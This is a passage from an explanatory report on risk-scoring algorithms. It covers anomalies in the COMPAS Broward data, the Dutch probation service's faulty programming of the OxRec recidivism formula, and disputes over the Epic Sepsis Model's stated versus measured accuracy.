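The Broward cut-points differ widely from the guide's row for violence, but six of the nine equal its row for the general score. They also conflict with the records of the two men above. A violence score of −0.95 would fall in decile 2 on the Broward row, but it is in decile 9 both in the file and on the guide's violence row.

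The most likely explanation is that the researchers mixed up the two scores somewhere in this part of their analysis. If they also did so when calculating the match rates, the low rates of 6% and 28% for these two scores could arise even if the software followed the published table closely. Under the guide's violence row, every general score above −0.6 falls in decile 10, so the only general scores that could match are those already in decile 10. Under the general row, every violence score up to −1.3 falls in decile 1, and almost all the matches would be people already in that decile.

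Swapping the labels would not fully resolve the discrepancy, though, because the general score would then be the perfectly ordered one, and the two men's general scores are out of order. The researchers have published their code and data, so anyone could rerun the comparison. Until someone does, the two men's scores are better evidence than the percentages.

The 2% for failure to appear probably has a simpler cause, which is that the comparison applied one scale's table to another scale's scores. The 2012 guide mentions failure-to-appear scales as an option for pretrial services but prints no cut-points for one. The nearest row is for Pretrial Release Risk, a newer scale that Northpointe built from Michigan data to predict missed court dates and new felony arrests together. The highest value in that row is 8.01, while the two men in Broward have raw scores of 19 and 21. Northpointe was still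 describing a separate failure-to-appear scale in 2009, and Broward seems to have used that one. This explanation depends on the 2019 edition having the same rows. If it does, the 2% is not evidence of a faulty conversion, though the missing table is still a fault in the guide.

### What could have disturbed the order

Even if the match rates are unreliable, the software or the file gave a lower score a higher decile. Van Woerkom and colleagues list several possible causes and do not choose between them.

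One possible explanation is that the software compared people with different norm groups. According to Northpointe's guide, the software by default compares each person with a composite group of the same sex, and the narrower groups that an agency can choose are also single-sex. The printed cut-points come from one composite group of 7,381 people, which the guide doesn't divide by sex. The table apparently doesn't match any group the software offers, so some mismatch between the two is likely.

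Broward may have used another table. Northpointe offered to help sites create local norms once they had enough data, and Rudin and colleagues write that COMPAS adjusts the final score to a local population. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010), a study for the Broward Sheriff's Office, mentions separate calibrations for men and women but recommends testing any instrument in the place that uses it.

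Van Woerkom and colleagues doubt that norm groups explain their pair, since both are men, aged 23 and 31. But the guide's groups also differ by setting, so the software could have compared one man with jail inmates and the other with probationers. A stronger objection is that a norm group applies to every scale, so switching between groups should have disturbed the order of both the general and violence scores. Yet one of them was in perfect order across the whole file, which also suggests that men and women shared one table for that score, contrary to the guide's default.

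Tables can also change over time. Northpointe reports in the guide that its latest revision reweighted the norm data to reflect the actual proportions of people in prison, in jail and on probation. According to the draft report *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, Wisconsin's corrections department had used the composite group for everyone and was using about 21,000 assessments from 2012 and 2013 to choose a replacement. If Broward made a similar change during 2013 or 2014, one file would contain results from two tables. The change would affect just one of the two main scores only if that scale alone were revised, which is possible.

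The file itself may have caused the break in order, but only if it pairs a raw score with the wrong decile. This could happen if someone was assessed twice and the file combines the raw score from one assessment with the decile from the other. ProPublica assembled the criminal histories separately from the scores, matching people by name and date of birth. A wrong match would give someone the wrong arrest record, but it wouldn't change the link between a raw score and its decile, and neither would swapping two people's complete scores.

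Most of the raw scores probably belong to the right people, but no similar evidence confirms the deciles. Rudin and colleagues found that the lowest raw scores at each age follow a smooth curve, with only a handful of exceptions. If many raw scores had been assigned to the wrong people, some young defendants would have the very low scores of older ones, well below the curve.

Other known faults in the ProPublica data don't affect the conversion. *It's COMPASlicated* lists a two-year follow-up that counts arrests after a defendant's case had closed, follow-up periods that differ between people who were rearrested and people who were not, and a restricted range of risk scores. The first two distort any estimate of how well COMPAS predicts, and the third affects which scores appear in the file. None of them can make 0.11 rank above 0.14.

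Finally, an implementation error may have caused the software to look up the wrong row or misread a cut-point. The published results do not specifically support this explanation.

Several checks would help distinguish these causes. Sorting the records by sex and by setting should restore the order if norm groups are responsible, and sorting them by date should do so if Northpointe changed the table. Another check is to find the smallest number of general scores that would have to be deleted to restore the order. A few dozen would suggest data errors, and several thousand would suggest a second table. To test for a software fault, the sheriff's office would have to compare the two men's original reports with the file, then re-enter their answers under the same version and norm group. For now, the evidence fits either a revised table for one scale or a small number of damaged records better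 than it fits a software fault.

The cause matters for research as well as for the two men. ProPublica used only decile scores to compare errors between black and white defendants, and many later studies did the same. Wrong deciles would affect their results, but not the age curve, which Rudin and colleagues drew from raw scores.

### 137, 26 or six inputs

Researchers and the company have also disagreed about how many facts go into a COMPAS score. Early drafts by Rudin and colleagues describe COMPAS as based on 137 variables, the figure Dressel and Farid used in a 2018 article in *Science Advances*. equivant called this "highly misleading" and said the risk assessment has "six inputs only". Rudin and colleagues changed the wording to "up to 137" in their published article. In their rejoinder to Northpointe, they accepted that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the 137.

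| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 137 | Variables from the whole questionnaire |
| 28 | Items behind the violence score, according to the 2012 guide |
| 26 | Items in the violence score's three subscales (9 on past violence, 5 on noncompliance, 12 on work and education) |
| 6 | "Inputs" to the risk assessment, according to equivant |
| 5 | Terms in the printed equation for the violence score |

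The 28 items are presumably the 26 plus the two ages. This sum is uncertain because the same table in the guide lists 11 items for the work and education subscale, which would make the total 27.

The figure of 137 is a fair measure of how much information COMPAS collects from people. Rudin and colleagues point out that the questions cover sensitive matters, such as whether a person's mother was ever arrested, and argue that agencies shouldn't collect such answers unless they need them.

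The chance of a wrong score depends more on the number of items behind that score than on the length of the whole questionnaire. Rudin and colleagues warn that with more than 100 questions, an error rate of 1% could put several wrong entries on almost every questionnaire. At that rate, if errors are independent, about 75% of questionnaires with 137 answers would contain at least one error, and about 40% would contain two or more. Only about 23% would have an error among the 26 items that feed the violence score, so using all 137 answers exaggerates the risk to that score. Counting only the formula's six inputs would give about 6%, which is too low because a subscale counts as one input but a clerk can mistype any of the answers in it.

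Counting subscales is still a reasonable way to describe a formula, but for both main scores it produces a number close to equivant's six, not six itself. The violence equation has five terms. For the general score, van Woerkom and colleagues quote a list of seven from Northpointe's 2016 reply to ProPublica: criminal involvement, drug problems, age at assessment, age at first adjudication, number of prior arrests, arrest rate, and work and education. The 2012 guide names only four primary factors for the same score. They include criminal associates, which is not on the 2016 list, but not work and education. equivant did not name its six inputs or say which score it meant, so even a reader with all these documents couldn't tell what the company was counting.

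## OxRec: a public formula wrongly programmed

Outsiders had to infer how COMPAS works from its results because Northpointe keeps the weights secret. Researchers at the University of Oxford built OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, as a non-commercial product and published its questions, weights and equations. The Dutch probation service programmed OxRec into its own case system in 2018. For about seven years, that system gave prosecutors and judges figures that did not match the published formula.

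Government inspectors found the faults in 2025 when they read the program code. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the inspectorate that supervises the Dutch justice system, published the findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026).

### How the score reaches a judge

Three organizations share probation work in the Netherlands, advising prosecutors and judges on people suspected or convicted of a crime, and all three use the same software. For each report, an officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions about the person, including sex, age, time in detention, violent offenses, education, work, income, neighborhood and drug use. The software estimates the chance of any new offense, called general reoffending, and the chance of a new violent offense, each within one year and within two. It then sorts the two-year figures into categories.

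| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reoffending | under 30% | 30% to 49% | 50% or more |
| Violent reoffending | under 10% | 10% to 29% | 30% or more |

The percentages and categories go into the officer's report automatically. In 2023 and 2024, the service used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year. The inspectors found 97 published court rulings that cite its results, all of them for general reoffending. The actual number of such rulings is probably higher, because Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings.

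The formula comes from Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s for estimating patients' chances of survival. Its age is one reason lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers OxRec, a question that Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, examine. Leaving aside a later adjustment for the Netherlands, a Cox model turns the total of the weights for a person's answers into a probability like this:

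chance of reoffending = 1 − S^(e^total)

Here S is the chance that someone with a total of zero will *not* reoffend in the period, and e is about 2.718. Because the total is an exponent, each weight multiplies the person's hazard, the rate at which people with those answers reoffend.

### Three faults in the program

The inspectorate found three faults. The version history, the code and the design documents showed that all three had been there since the launch in 2018.

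OxRec has one formula for people who have been in detention and another for people who have not, and the program swapped them. The formula for detained people gives higher risks. Suppose it gives 52% where the other gives 46%, with all other answers the same. A man who had spent a year in prison would get 46% and be labeled "medium" instead of "high", while a suspect who had never been locked up would get 52% and be labeled "high" instead of "medium".

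The second fault was that the program treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. The swap cancelled out this error, so these people still got the right formula.

| Person | Formula that should apply | Formula the program used | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not detained | non-detained | detained | too high |
| Detained under 6 months | detained | detained | unaffected |
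| Detained 6 months or more | detained | non-detained | too low |

Correcting only the swap would therefore create a new error for people with short stays. The service corrected the swap in autumn 2025, according to the justice ministry's letter to parliament about the inspectors' findings (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026). The letter mentions "some" other changes but doesn't specify whether the six-month rule was among them. If it wasn't, people with short stays got risk estimates that were too low from then until the service stopped using OxRec in February 2026.

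The third fault was a wrong weight for drug misuse in the formula for general reoffending. The published weight is 0.571, but the program used 0.512. It therefore multiplied the hazard by about 1.67 (e^0.512) instead of 1.77 (e^0.571), which made the hazard about 6% too low for everyone with a drug problem.

The effect on the final percentage is small. Someone whose correct risk is 40% has a 60% chance of not reoffending. If we ignore the Dutch adjustment, a hazard at 0.943 of its proper value raises that chance to 0.60^0.943, or about 62%, and the risk falls to 38%. The label would still be "medium". But a drug user with a correct risk of 51% would get 49% and drop from "high" to "medium". By the same calculation, this fault alone lowers the category of drug users whose correct risk is between 50% and about 52%, or between 30% and about 31.5%.

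### Deliberate changes to the method

The Dutch version also contains deliberate changes to the original OxRec. The developers had set the weights using records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. Before the launch, at the probation service's request, they tested the formula on Dutch records of 15,401 people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The formula also greatly overestimated the risk of reoffending, so the developers recalibrated it by lowering everyone's result in the same way.

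The inspectors object that OxRec still relies on old data about Swedish prisoners, while the Dutch service also uses it for people who have not been convicted. Seena Fazel, one of the developers, disputed this in an email quoted in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), saying that the researchers had revised the model for the Dutch prison and probation population and published the results. Both descriptions are partly right, because the recalibration used Dutch data to set the average level of risk but kept the Swedish weights for each answer, which determine how the formula ranks people.

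Definitions also changed for 11 of the 13 questions. In the Swedish data, a person had a job if they did paid work for at least four hours a month. Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after children. A weight that measures the effect of paid work may not suit this broader group, and the Dutch validation study acknowledged that such changes might have made the predictions worse. The study published the new definitions along with the lower AUC, but readers could not have learned from it that the formulas had been swapped.

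The original formula had two further inputs, migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The service left out migration background because using it would have meant treating people differently by ethnicity. Instead, the program gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of Swedish prisoners had one. Severe mental illness was missing from the Dutch data, so the formula treats everyone as not having it, and officers cannot enter it. People with psychosis therefore get a lower risk than the original formula would give them.

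The inspectorate accepts that there can be good reasons to drop an input, but criticizes how it was done. Filling in an average is a normal technique for studying a whole population. It gives the wrong figure for an individual, because a person either has a migration background or doesn't, and the average of 30.75% matches neither case. The usual solution is to re-estimate all the weights without the dropped input, since each weight depends on which other inputs are in the formula.

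### What the 21% measures

To estimate the combined effect, the inspectors listed all of the more than 2.9 million possible combinations of answers. For each one, they calculated the risk with the correct formula and as the service's software did it, then compared the resulting categories.

| Category given by the software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
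| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

"Correct" here means that the software gave the same category as the formula. The simulation did not involve any real outcomes, so it did not test whether the predictions came true. *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, a DutchNews.nl article (2026), reports that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", which readers could easily take to mean that 80% of its forecasts were right.

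The figure of 21% is a share of combinations of answers and does not involve any real people. Every combination counts once, however rare it is, so a married woman of 60 with a high income, a drug problem and two years in prison counts as much as an unemployed single man of 25. The share of people with a wrong category could therefore be higher or lower. In its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the inspectorate nevertheless writes that the software assessed the risk incorrectly in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations", which rounds 21% up and treats combinations as actual cases.

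Severe mental illness is a yes-or-no input, so half of the combinations in a complete list describe people who have it. Fazel told NL Times that no more than 3% of people in comparable groups do, and that leaving it out would have little effect. He is probably right about the overall numbers, but 3% of 43,500 uses a year is still about 1,300, and in those cases leaving it out always produces an underestimate.

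Detention may distort the result in a similar way. Three of the questionnaire's four answers for length of detention are six months or more. If the list gives each answer equal weight, it contains a great many long-term prisoners, the group whose risk the swap lowered. The inspectors found that the software underestimated the risk of general reoffending in 75% of combinations, and the press release says that this happened "in most cases". Overestimates could be much more common than the simulation suggests among the people the service advises on, many of whom may never have been detained.

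The swap could have harmed the people being assessed as well as the public. Public discussion was mostly about dangerous people whom the software had made look safe, and one member of parliament asked how many violent offenders had been released early because of it. But the swap also made people who had not been detained look more dangerous than the formula would have, and some of them were suspects awaiting a judge's decision.

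The 21% includes both the effect of programming errors and the effect of leaving out migration background and severe mental illness, which were in the inspectors' correct version. Part of the measured error therefore comes from a decision made to avoid discrimination. The ministry's letter and later answers to parliament attribute the whole 21% to implementation faults, which overstates what the inspectors found.

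The same problem affects the claim, repeated in the press release, that the swapped formulas kept OxRec from ever giving an accurate prediction. None of the three programming faults would have changed the result for someone who was detained for three months and had no drug problem. That person's figure was inaccurate only because of the omitted inputs.

Most of the 21% probably comes from the programming, though. The omitted inputs also affect the violence score, yet only about 6% of its categories changed. The inspectors explain that the formulas for detained and non-detained people differ less for violence, so swapping them has less effect. This suggests that the swap is the main cause of the larger errors in general reoffending. Rerunning the simulation with only the three programming faults would show whether that is right.

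Fazel considers the impact overstated. He told NL Times that he and his colleagues had simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. His result and the inspectors' may not conflict as much as they seem to. In the inspectors' simulation, the underestimates of general reoffending averaged 4.9 percentage points and the overestimates 6.2. If the two are allowed to cancel out, the average is an underestimate of only about 2 points:

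(0.75 × 4.9) − (0.25 × 6.2) ≈ 2.1

If they are added together, the average error is about 5 points, and some errors were larger than 15. In his statement, Fazel doesn't specify which kind of average he used, or whether it was for general or violent reoffending. A small average would not help a suspect whose own figure was 15 points too high.

### Why nobody noticed for seven years

Publishing the formula did lead to scrutiny. In 2020, the law professor Gijs van Dijck criticized OxRec after studying the research behind it. Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec* summarizes his objections, which include wide margins of error and a risk of unequal treatment by race or social class. He was particularly concerned that a person's neighborhood could stand in for their ethnicity. Members of parliament raised this with the minister, who replied that August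 in answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2020), the lower house. In an article written with Fazel, the probation service defended the tool, saying that the neighborhood score changed a person's result by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average.

All of them were discussing the published formula, but by then the service's software had been computing something else for two years. Its errors in estimating general reoffending were probably larger for many people than the effect of the neighborhood score. Publishing a formula lets anyone criticize the design of a score, but checking whether a program follows that design requires reading the code or comparing the program's results with the formula's.

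The Dutch validation study could not have found the faults either. It applied the formula to records from 2011 and 2012, years before the service had the software. The AUC of 0.68 is therefore for the formula, and nobody seems to have published one for the program that officers used. The swap raised the scores of one group and lowered those of another, which could have made the program rank people less accurately.

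Officers had little chance of noticing the errors. Their screens showed the percentages but not the weights, and they often don't find out whether someone they advised on has reoffended. Their training also encouraged them to trust the tool. The inspectorate quotes an internal podcast that compared an officer's own judgment to the toss of a coin. For cases where OxRec's rating is "low" and the officer thinks "medium", the podcast suggested checking whether the percentage is one or two points away from the next category, and adjusting one's judgment accordingly. The drug fault could change the percentage by about two points, which was enough to alter the result of that check.

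Officers' final judgments agreed with OxRec's category in 78% of cases, but it is unknown how often they would have reached the same judgment without it. The inspectors interviewed five officers, too few to represent the service. They heard that officers gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment and that it sometimes decided doubtful cases. Some officers also said they could depart from it if they gave reasons.

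The service was in the best position to find the errors because it had both the code and the published formula. Testing a few invented cases with known answers would have exposed the swap. But the inspectors found too few software tests to catch such faults, no regular validation, and no single person or body responsible for the algorithms. The limited expertise was scattered across the three organizations.

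The same inspection covered three other published tools, which the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offenses. The inspectors found no programming faults in how these calculate their scores. These tools are easier to check than OxRec because they add up whole points and the officer can see the points for each question, but three tools are too few to show that this explains the lack of faults. Their manuals also require combining the results when an officer uses more than one of them, but the software doesn't do this, so officers have to do it by hand.

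Official descriptions did not reveal the problem even after the service knew about it. In December 2025, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, described the tool as in use and its weights as scientifically based. It linked to the validation study and gave the correct cut-points, but did not mention the faults, which the inspectors had reported to the service's directors five months earlier. A separate entry for the Salvation Army's probation branch, last changed in February 2026, lists the tool as "in development" and does not mention the faults either.

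### Responsibility and the suspension

Fazel told NL Times that the faulty predictions came from errors in the local software, and that he and the other developers "were not involved in this". In a description published by CEP, a European probation organization, the probation service said it integrated the Dutch version "in cooperation with the University of Oxford". Both statements can be true if the researchers worked on the model and the service wrote the program. The inspectors also refer to the software as the service's own.

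The service is therefore responsible for the three programming faults, but it shares responsibility for the omitted inputs with the developers. The developers ran the Dutch validation without those inputs and supplied the figure of 30.75%, and the service chose to use the resulting formula on individuals. Fazel's statement is accurate about the code but doesn't cover everything the inspectors counted as a faulty prediction.

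The inspectors told the directors of the three organizations about their first findings in July 2025. The service stopped using OxRec on February 12, 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, officers would have used it about 25,000 more times in between, though the swap was no longer present from autumn onward. A member of parliament asked why this had taken so long. The Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026) records the state secretary for justice's answer that the change affected the daily work of many officers and that the service needed time to prepare new working arrangements. That may explain why the service could not drop the tool immediately, but not why it could not have warned judges and prosecutors in the meantime that the figures might be wrong. The published answers do not mention any such warning.

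During the suspension, officers still assess the risk of reoffending with a structured questionnaire and their own judgment, and a colleague checks the result. The service wants to bring OxRec back because responsible use of the tool makes advice more efficient and consistent, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal note that the ministry released. The service has promised to verify the whole program first, and will also examine whether the questions about neighborhood and income discriminate.

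### Past cases

The government has not ordered a review of past cases. The state secretary told parliament that nobody can establish afterward whether the faults led officers to give different advice, let alone whether judges would have decided differently, because human judgment can't be reconstructed. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), another member asked whether anyone was known to have demonstrably received a heavier punishment than they should have because of the algorithms, and the answer was no. Jessica Westerik, the director of one of the three organizations, could not rule out that the system had led to early releases or longer sentences, but told Dutch television she thought it very unlikely, DutchNews.nl reports.

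The state secretary is right that no calculation can recover what an officer would have written, but the service may be able to recalculate the scores. The inspectorate notes that the service could have used the data it had collected since 2018 to retrain OxRec. If those records include officers' answers to the 13 questions, the service could run them through the correct formula and find every report that gave the wrong category. It could then identify the cases where the officer agreed with that category and the person is still in prison or under supervision. This would not prove that anyone's sentence was wrong, but it would show defendants and their lawyers which reports to look at again. It would also show how many people were given a wrong category, which the figure of 21% of combinations does not.

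Without such a review, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody was harmed. Defendants would have had little reason to suspect the figures in their reports, and those affected cannot know that theirs was wrong unless they recalculate it themselves.

The state secretary expected to update parliament in autumn 2026 on the repairs and the inspectors' other recommendations. By early December, no update or relaunch appears to have become public.

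## The Epic sepsis score: stated and measured accuracy

The Epic Sepsis Model is a score that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection. Its maker, Epic Systems, told hospitals that its AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients, they got 0.63. The dispute is over how well the model predicts sepsis. Nobody seems to have alleged that its program departs from its formula, as OxRec's did.

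### What Epic told hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection in which organs start to fail. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but in its early hours sepsis is hard to tell from other illnesses, so hospitals want a warning before it becomes obvious.

Epic's main product is an electronic health record, the software in which staff keep patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. The first version of the sepsis model, released in 2018, runs inside that record. Every 15 to 20 minutes, it uses a form of logistic regression to score each patient from 0 to 100 based on their latest data. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. The inputs include antibiotics, which doctors usually order only once they suspect an infection.

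Epic gave customers an information sheet with the AUC range. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built and tested the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic kept the model proprietary, so people outside the company could not study it without a customer's access.

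Hundreds of hospitals were using the score by 2021, though it had received little independent testing. It was easy to adopt because 56% of US hospitals and health systems already had Epic's record software, and federal rules were loose. The University of Michigan's hospital had a license. Karandeep Singh, a professor there who chaired a committee on machine learning tools, became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their products worked or performed.

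### The Michigan test

Singh and his colleagues published their results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They used the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Their definition of sepsis combined the surveillance definition of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a second existing definition, which required a diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 6.6%.

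The AUC was 0.63, with a margin of error of about 0.01. At a threshold of 6, the score raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Scaled down to 1,000 hospital stays and rounded, the results look like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Staff would respond to 181 alerts and find 22 cases, about one for every eight patients they examined. Singh gives the same ratio in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an announcement by IHPI, the University of Michigan's health policy institute. Healthcare Innovation reports 15 patients per case with a single alert per patient, which doesn't fit these counts. If staff reassessed patients every time the score passed the threshold, they would have to evaluate 109 to find one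 who would develop sepsis within the next four hours.

An alert is most useful when nobody has noticed the sepsis yet. To estimate how often that was the case, the researchers checked which patients had received antibiotics by three hours after the onset of sepsis. Of the 22 patients with sepsis whom the score flagged, about 17 had received antibiotics in time and 5 had not. Of the 44 it missed, about 60% had received them in time anyway, leaving 18 whom neither the score nor the staff had caught early.

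The 5 patients in 1,000 correspond to 183 in the full sample. Jercich writes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. But 183 is 7% of all patients with sepsis, and about 21% (5 out of 23) of those who did not get timely antibiotics. That result is still poor, though it is three times the share Jercich reports.

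### How both figures could be right

Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis. Billing practices vary between hospitals and departments, and a bill for sepsis usually means that someone recognized it. If doctors overlooked a case and never coded it, Epic's test would have counted that patient as not having sepsis, and missing the case would not have lowered the score's measured accuracy.

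Epic also defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Epic therefore trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis, which differs from detecting sepsis before they do.

The timing matters because a doctor's orders can raise the score. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The order raises the score from 4 to 9 at 10:15, and the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis at noon. A researcher who counts every score before noon will credit the software with a warning nearly two hours early, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the alert. A researcher who counts only scores up to 10:00 will record a miss.

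Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), including Singh, later measured this effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They analyzed 77,582 stays at the same hospital, with the same software and definition of sepsis. They changed only which scores counted, using the highest one from each patient's eligible period.

| Scores that count | AUC | Cases caught at a threshold of 6 | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
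|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any order suggesting treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same score looks excellent, weak or no better than guessing, depending on the time window. The window matters so much because in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The university's announcement says the 2021 test left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Kamran and colleagues instead describe it as a test of predictions made before the onset of sepsis, and its result of 0.63 is almost identical to the figure in the middle row. If they are right, warnings that came after treatment had begun still raised the 2021 figure.

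Part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from predicting earlier, which is harder for any model because fewer test results are available. To separate this effect from the software's reliance on doctors' suspicions, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The earlier cutoff alone might therefore account for a drop of about 0.09, and reliance on doctors' orders may explain the remaining 0.06.

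The method also puts both models at a disadvantage, because a patient's highest score tends to rise the longer the software monitors them. Half of the patients with sepsis met the definition within 5 hours of admission, while half of the others stayed for more than 86 hours and so had much longer to reach a high score by chance. This could help explain an AUC below 0.5. The method is a fair test of alerts, since patients without sepsis who stay longer would set off more of them, but 0.47 is a harsh measure of how well the model estimates a patient's risk at any given moment.

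The model's accuracy also varies by hospital. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and other serious illnesses were more common. A more recent comparison at four health systems used one definition of sepsis, yet the AUC of the model's first version ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. That range covers almost the whole gap between Michigan's figure and the top of Epic's range.

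Epic's figure was therefore probably an honest result for its own definition of sepsis and its three health systems. The gap arose because a hospital would naturally read the figure as the accuracy of an early warning for its own patients. Epic could have prevented much of the misunderstanding by printing the definition of sepsis and the cutoff time beside the AUC, and by cautioning that other hospitals might get lower figures.

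### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich quotes. It said the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Epic said attending doctors and nurses would use a higher threshold and get fewer false alarms. It also said hospitals need to tune the model before using it.

The threshold affects the number of alerts but not the AUC, which measures only how well the score ranks patients. Raising the threshold would also have increased the share of cases missed, which was already 67%. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Kamran and colleagues write that the hospital's operations committee had chosen it for real alerts, so the researchers had not picked an unrealistic value to make the product look bad.

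Epic also argued that in live use the model would probably have identified the 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". This is Epic's best argument, because detecting a few cases early could justify many false alarms for a disease this deadly. But the model produced 6,971 alerts, or 38 for each of those 183 patients, and staff who see that many alerts are likely to start ignoring them. The study also could not show that anyone would have treated the 183 patients sooner.

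Epic said that its customers have "complete transparency" into the model. Customers could evidently learn a good deal about it, since Singh was able to explain how Epic had defined sepsis, but this did not help patients or researchers elsewhere.

The company's evidence of benefit came from Prisma Health in South Carolina, where a study of 11,500 patients linked the system to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. A 2023 study by Cull and colleagues supports Epic on both accuracy and benefit. They found an AUC of 0.83 using diagnosis codes, and the odds of dying in the hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, caution that this before-and-after comparison relied on billing codes. If staff become more alert to sepsis and record milder cases, the death rate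 among recorded cases falls even if treatment does not improve.

Most other outside tests have found the first version less accurate than Epic stated. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the published AUCs, the highest of which only matches the top of Epic's range. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools studies of five Epic models and finds that their AUCs were lower and more variable in outside tests than in Epic's own.

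### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It replaces the weighted sum with a large collection of decision trees, and each hospital system can train it on its own past patients. Epic also stopped using billing codes to define sepsis and adopted Sepsis-3, a standard research definition that requires a suspected infection and a measurable decline in organ function.

Singh and Andrew Wong, first author on the 2021 study, took part in the largest test so far, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. For each system, they found the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

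| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site and threshold. It kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

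This time, the results roughly agree with what Epic reports. Epic told Wong and colleagues that the score's AUC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Dutta and colleagues give Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88, also for three health systems. Neither team explains the difference. Wong and colleagues cite a video call with Epic staff as their source, which is hard for others to check.

The last column of the table concerns patients left out of the analysis. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who became septic in that period. At Michigan these were 30% of all cases. If they count as missed, the software caught about 42% of cases there (0.60 × 0.70) instead of 60%. Leaving these patients out is defensible, because a warning score can hardly predict sepsis that is already present on arrival, but the 60%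 figure doesn't apply to all of a hospital's sepsis cases.

Alerts can also inflate the software's measured accuracy. Under Sepsis-3, cultures and antibiotics count as the sign of a suspected infection. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient with failing organs, that patient may then count as a case the software predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, because staff at all four sites saw the alerts. They consider it small because sepsis rates did not change after the switch to the new version, and the old version had already been sending alerts.

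Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern US. They calculated scores for 198,494 visits and stays in 2024 without showing them to staff. They then tested the same scores against three definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Share of patients with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 |
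| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
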